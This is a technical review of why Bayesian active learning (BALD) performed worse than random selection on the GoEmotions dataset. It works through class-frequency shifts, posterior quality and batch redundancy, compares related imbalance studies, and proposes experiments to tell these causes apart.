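Inoshita and Ueno tested BALD on GoEmotions in 2026, using their sampled linear layer on a frozen language model. Each run added 500 comments in each of 20 rounds, for a total of 10,000. These are the final accuracies on validation comments in three runs of each method:

| Selection | Accuracies |
|---|---|
| BALD | 0.297, 0.084, 0.201 |
| Total entropy | 0.461, 0.457, 0.457 |
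| Random | 0.456, 0.453, 0.454 |

About a third of GoEmotions comments are neutral, so a classifier that always predicted "neutral" would have an accuracy of about 0.33. All three BALD runs were less accurate than this. The worst run was slightly less accurate than always predicting "admiration", the label of 9.5% of the training comments.

Inoshita and Ueno attribute the collapse to BALD concentrating too heavily on rare classes. This can be true only to a limited extent, because the five rarest emotions have 808 training examples between them. Even if BALD had selected every one, they would make up only 8% of the 10,000 comments.

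"Rare" could cover more than five of the 28 classes. The damage would then come more from displacing comments in common classes than from the rare comments themselves, and the neutral class could lose the most.

### What a shortage of neutral comments would do

A classifier's predictions depend partly on how often it saw each class in training. Let π(k) be the share of class k in the whole pool and π′(k) its share in the selected data. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given the text x is proportional to p(x|k)π(k). If selection changes the class shares but leaves the mix of comments within each class alone, the classifier learns

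q(k|x) ∝ p(k|x) × π′(k)/π(k)

Suppose the correct probability of "neutral" for a comment is 80%, so the odds are 4 to 1. If "neutral" falls from 33% to 5% of the training data, its ratio π′/π is 0.05/0.33, or 0.15. The other classes together rise from 67% to 95%, a ratio of 1.42. The odds therefore shrink to 4 × 0.15/1.42, or 0.43 to 1, and the classifier gives "neutral" a probability of 30%.

The remaining 70% goes to the emotions. If the correct probabilities were 80% neutral, 10% approval and 10% spread over other emotions, approval would rise to 35% and become the top answer. The classifier's answer would then differ from the majority label, even though the comment and its raters had not changed.

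| Correct probability of "neutral" | Neutral is 31% of training data | 15% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 91% |
| 95% | 95% | 87% | 67% |
| 80% | 78% | 59% | 30% |
| 60% | 58% | 35% | 14% |

The 31% column shows roughly what would happen if BALD took all 808 examples of the five rarest emotions and chose the rest at random. The predictions hardly change, so an excess of these emotions can't explain the collapse by itself. A severe shortage of neutral comments could explain much of it.

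The table also suggests why the traffic experiment avoided this problem. Most photographs of cars are presumably clear, and an item with a correct probability of 99% stays above 90% even after a severe shift. Annotators often disagree about the emotion in a comment, and the top answer changes on those contested items. The same change in class shares can therefore do serious harm on GoEmotions but none on Mio-TCD.

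The calculation is an illustration, because nobody has reported what share of the comments BALD selected were neutral. It also treats selection as if BALD chose comments by their labels, but BALD chooses them by their text, before anyone labels them. Selecting a text does not change how people would label it, so a flexible model with plenty of data would still learn the right probabilities. A linear layer trained on few neutral comments has to extrapolate, and may make much the same error as the formula predicts.

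It is also unclear whether the pool contained neutral comments at all. Inoshita and Ueno call the active-learning test a "27-class" setup in their discussion of limitations, and GoEmotions has 27 emotions plus neutral. The test also probably differed from their main experiment, in which classifiers trained on all 43,410 comments got only 38% to 39% of test comments right, less than random selection achieved here with 10,000. Elsewhere, however, they attribute BALD's failure to the class counts, including neutral's 14,219. If they did leave neutral out, the same formula applies to admiration and the other common emotions, but BALD would have had to neglect several of them to do as much damage.

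Even with neutral in the pool, its absence can't account for the worst run. A classifier that got every neutral comment wrong could still score up to 0.67. A score of 0.297 would mean it got 44% of the emotional comments right, which is plausible, but the worst run's 0.084 would mean it got only about 13% of them right.

### Rival explanations

Inoshita and Ueno omit two results that would settle much of this. They say they measure both accuracy and macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for all classes, but they report only accuracy for the active-learning runs. If BALD had made the classifier better on rare classes and worse on common ones, macro-F1 should have held steady or risen while accuracy fell. If macro-F1 also collapsed, the classifier had failed. Inoshita and Ueno also don't report how many comments BALD selected from each class, although their explanation depends on it.

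Total entropy did slightly better than random selection on this dataset, even though it should favor comments with contested labels more strongly than BALD does. This makes contested labels a less likely explanation for BALD's result, although BALD can also select such comments while its posterior samples still disagree about them. When Atighehchian and colleagues gave some CIFAR-10 images random labels, BALD became less effective but still did better than random selection. With the highest level of noise, apparently 10% of labels, BALD's loss after 10,000 labels was 0.62, compared with 0.64 for random selection and 0.57 for total entropy. Without the noise, the losses were 0.53, 0.58 and 0.52.

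Redundant batches are a more plausible explanation. BALD took the 500 highest-scoring comments in each round and could have taken hundreds of similar ones. Total entropy could have done the same, but its highest scores may be spread over more kinds of comment. However, Atighehchian and colleagues also used batches of 500, on CIFAR-10, and BALD's loss after 10,000 labels was 0.42, compared with 0.54 for random selection. BALD fell behind random selection only with batches of 2,000, and only early on. Batches of 500 are therefore not always too large, although they may be for a different score on different data.

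A poor posterior seems to best explain the differences between runs. Entropy's three accuracies lie within 0.004 of one another, while BALD's range from 0.084 to 0.297. The rare classes are the same in every run, so a simple preference for them should have lowered accuracy by a similar amount each time. A feedback loop would have less predictable effects. A badly trained layer would produce misleading disagreement, BALD would then select unhelpful comments, and training on them would make the next layer worse.

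The sampler may have approximated the posterior poorly. It had apparently not converged even in the main experiment. Its update rule also multiplies the gradient by the number of training comments. With unchanged settings, a layer trained on 500 comments would take gradient steps about 87 times smaller than one trained on all 43,410, and could easily underfit in the early rounds. Atighehchian and colleagues found that underfitted networks made BALD worse than random selection, while overfitted networks did less harm. The same sampler trained the classifiers for the other two methods, which reached 0.46, so it can learn from a reasonable set of comments. The problem would mainly affect selection, because BALD depends entirely on the differences between posterior samples.

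### Does uncertainty favor rare classes or common ones?

Several studies of images found that selection concentrated on common classes rather than rare ones. In *GALAXY*, Zhang, Katz-Samuels and Nowak (2022) studied pools in which one class dominates, such as 500 images of one CIFAR-100 class and 49,500 images of everything else, grouped as one class. When they selected the images with the least confident predictions, most came from the dominant class.

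The reason is that a classifier trained on unbalanced data may put its boundary in the wrong place. Suppose images are rare only when their rare-class score is above 0.8. The images with scores near 0.5, which look the most uncertain, then all belong to the dominant class. The paper proves that in the worst case uncertainty sampling selects no rare images. If the labels instead change at 0.2, all the images near 0.5 are rare. Uncertainty sampling can therefore select too many images from either class, depending on which side of the true boundary the classifier puts its own.

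GALAXY searches for the true boundary between classes. It sorts the pool by the classifier's score, finds the closest two images with different labels, and requests a label for the image halfway between them. If the classes separate cleanly, repeating this step with 1,000 images in between finds where the classes change after about ten labels. GALAXY then selects images from both sides of that boundary. On house numbers with two classes, it reached a balanced accuracy of 92% with 1,700 labels, while the next best method needed 2,500. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracies for the individual classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

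In *VaB-AL*, Choi, Yi and colleagues (2020) give examples in which dropout uncertainty also favored the dominant class, airplanes. In *Class-Balanced Active Learning for Image Classification*, Zolfaghari Bengar, van de Weijer and colleagues (2021) found that the images selected by standard methods roughly followed the class frequencies of the pool and became more unbalanced over successive rounds. Uncertainty-based selection therefore does not always favor rare classes. It may have done so on GoEmotions, but the class counts needed to check this are missing.

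### Rare examples and noisy examples

A classifier gives a low probability to the recorded label of both a rare comment and a mislabeled one, so the two can be hard to tell apart. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) tested whether training could distinguish them. They built versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which 20% of the images were unusual, 20% had shuffled labels and 60% were typical. During training, they ranked the images by the probability that the network gave to the recorded label.

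With ordinary training, the ranks of the unusual and mislabeled images overlapped, and by the end this score could not separate the two groups. With random flips and crops of the training images, the network gradually learned the unusual images, while most mislabeled ones stayed at the bottom. Flipping and cropping only the 20% of images with the lowest scores kept the groups apart throughout training. It also gave the best test accuracy on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 altering all the images worked better.

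The distinction matters because unusual examples call for more data of the same kind, while mislabeled ones need to be corrected or removed. But the method needs a label for every example, so it can sort the comments BALD has selected once they are labeled, but it can't help choose new ones. The experiment also kept the classes balanced, so its unusual images were rare within their class rather than members of a rare class.

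In GoEmotions, two of the rarest emotions, grief and nervousness, are also the most contested. When one rater calls a comment grief and another calls it sadness, there is no wrong label to remove. If BALD did favor rare emotions, it would also have collected many contested comments, and accuracy alone can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of disagreement.

### Information about the predictions that matter

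Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, identify a more general weakness of BALD. It values any information about the model's parameters, whether or not that information improves predictions on the items people care about. Their alternative is the *expected predictive information gain* (EPIG):

EPIG(x) = E[I(y; y* | x, x*)]

Here x is a candidate item with label y, and x* is an item drawn at random from the *target distribution*, the distribution of inputs on which the model will have to make predictions. The score is the average amount of information that y gives about y*, the label of x*.

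Suppose the model is uncertain about two unrelated kinds of comment, one rare and one common. For the rare kind, it assigns equal probability to everyone answering A and everyone answering B. For the common kind, it assigns equal probability to a 90/10 split in favor of A and a 90/10 split in favor of B. The BALD score is 1 bit for the rare kind and 0.53 bits for the common kind, so BALD selects the rare comment.

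| Share of rare kind in target distribution | EPIG, rare comment (bits) | EPIG, common comment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.16 |

If only 1% of future comments are of the rare kind, EPIG scores the common kind much higher. If the two kinds are weighted equally, its ranking matches BALD's. The user has to decide which weighting is right. Ordinary accuracy corresponds to the first and balanced accuracy to the second.

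In the EPIG experiments, BALD did worse as the pool grew, because larger pools contain more odd items. It did far worse than random selection on a simple two-dimensional problem with 100,000 candidates, even though the pool and the test data came from the same distribution. Odd comments could have caused the same problem on GoEmotions. For a linear layer, the variance of a raw score is xᵀΣx, where x is the comment's features and Σ is the covariance of the weights. Comments with extreme features can therefore have high epistemic uncertainty whatever their class.

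Bickford Smith and colleagues also tested an unbalanced version of MNIST, in which five digits were ten times as common as the other five but all ten counted equally in the test. EPIG beat BALD and random selection. Its largest advantage over BALD came when the task was to distinguish 1s from 7s in a pool of all ten digits, most of which were irrelevant. The digits are clear, so these results don't show how well EPIG would perform on comments that annotators label differently.

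When the pool has the wrong class frequencies, EPIG can draw its target items from the pool with weights

w(x) = Σₖ π*(k) q(k|x) / q̄(k)

where π*(k) is the desired share of class k and q̄(k) is the model's average probability for that class over the pool. This is the class-frequency formula again, used to choose targets. It relies on the model's own probabilities, which are least reliable for rare classes at the start of training.

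### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons do not give a clear winner on unbalanced data. The broadest is by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors*, who tested several methods on texts and images. They did not include BALD. The table shows balanced test accuracy in percent, with 20% of the pool labeled, for datasets in which a merged class dominates:

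| Dataset | Random | Least confident | Core-set | BADGE | GALAXY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trec (questions) | 89.5 | 95.0 | 95.6 | 96.0 | 94.8 |
| AGNews (news articles) | 73.4 | 78.8 | 78.6 | 79.2 | 78.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.9 | 77.8 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.4 | 48.7 | 46.2 | 44.5 | 40.9 |

Core-set selects items whose features are far from those of items already labeled. BADGE selects items that are both uncertain and different from one another. Selecting the items with the least confident predictions beat both GALAXY and random selection on all four datasets, even though Zhang, Katz-Samuels and Nowak designed GALAXY for this kind of imbalance. Selecting by uncertainty can therefore work well on unbalanced text.

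The study's own method combines a small classifier with a large pretrained model, and uses the pretrained model's predictions in place of human labels where the two models together are confident. On both CIFAR datasets, it beat every method in the table, but the pretrained model alone already scored 80.2% and 59.8%. On the two text datasets, where the pretrained model did badly, BADGE did slightly better than the study's method. The method is therefore most useful when a pretrained model can already classify the data well.

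Two other studies support selecting data for variety or class balance. In *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), core-set and BADGE gave higher accuracy than standard uncertainty methods on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, and adding a clustering step to the paper's own uncertainty score gave the best result. *Labeled TrustSet Guided* (2026) uses a class-balanced set of labeled examples to guide selection. It performed best of the methods compared on long-tailed CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which the paper attributes partly to the balancing.

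In *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift*, Combes, Coeurjolly and Derville (2026) separately varied how rare defects were in the pool and how far the pool's defect rate differed from the test set's, which other studies usually change together. Their networks marked defects pixel by pixel. Total entropy and core-set usually beat random selection even when defects were very rare, but the benefit shrank when the pool and test rates were far apart. Entropy has an advantage on this task because averaging it over an image tends to favor images with large defects.

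In *Translating Active Learning from Theory to Praxis for 3D Biomedical Segmentation*, Lüth found too little evidence that existing uncertainty methods beat well-designed random selection for three-dimensional medical scans. Lüth then developed a method that selects separately for each class and adds noise to the scores, varying the amount on a schedule. It reduced the number of annotations needed on four datasets that were not used to develop it. Because the method combines class balance with noise, which makes batches more varied, these results do not show which matters more.

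### Remedies and the causes they address

Class-balanced selection addresses an uneven mix of classes. Zolfaghari Bengar and colleagues choose the batch that minimizes

−Σᵢ s(xᵢ) + λ Σₖ |Ωₖ − Σᵢ q(k|xᵢ)|

where s is any uncertainty score, such as BALD, and the sums over i cover the selected items. Ωₖ is the number of labels that class k still needs for an equal share, and λ sets the importance of balance. Since the true labels are unknown, the method uses the classifier's probabilities to estimate how many items of each class a batch contains. On unbalanced versions of Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, this raised BALD's accuracy by only 0.07 to 0.36 percentage points.

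Equal shares could make results on GoEmotions worse. With 10,000 labels and 28 classes, each class would get 357, which is more than the number of training comments available for any of the five rarest emotions. Neutral would make up 3.6% of the data, even less than in the calculation above, and a comment that should be 80% neutral would be predicted as about 23% neutral. Inoshita and Ueno suggest a class-balanced version of BatchBALD as a remedy, but if a shortage of neutral comments caused the collapse, equal shares could reproduce it. Equal shares suit a test that counts all classes equally, but for ordinary accuracy the quotas should follow the class frequencies of the pool.

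The same caution applies to *Algorithm Selection for Deep Active Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2023). Its system switches between selection methods based on a reward for each new label. The reward is inversely proportional to the number of labels already collected for that class, so it is 100 times as large for a class with 10 labels as for one with 1,000. On nine of ten image datasets, the system did about as well as the best single method or better, which is useful when the best method isn't known in advance.

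BatchBALD, BADGE and core-set all avoid filling a batch with near-copies, and smaller batches also reduce redundancy. None of these methods guarantees a particular mix of classes or corrects a posterior whose samples disagree about the wrong comments. A better posterior, for example from an ensemble of fully trained networks, would address the second problem.

Correcting for class frequencies adjusts the predictions without changing which data are selected. The correction multiplies each predicted probability by π(k)/π′(k) and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the example, this turns the 30% back into 80%. We can compute π′ from the selected data and estimate π from a random sample of comments. With 500 random comments, the estimated share of neutral has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The same sample would contain about one comment labeled grief, so the correction is far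 less reliable for the rarest classes.

To decide between the causes, one could train the classifier on randomly chosen comments, matching the number BALD selected from each class. If accuracy collapses again, the class mix is enough to explain the failure. If it returns to about 0.46, the problem lies in which comments BALD chose within each class. Repeating the BALD runs with batches of 50 would then test for redundancy, and selecting with an ensemble would test the posterior. Replacing BALD's most contested comments with others from the same classes on which raters agreed would test for contested labels. These tests would need no new labels, since GoEmotions already has them all, and little computing, since the nine original runs took about four hours on one graphics processor.
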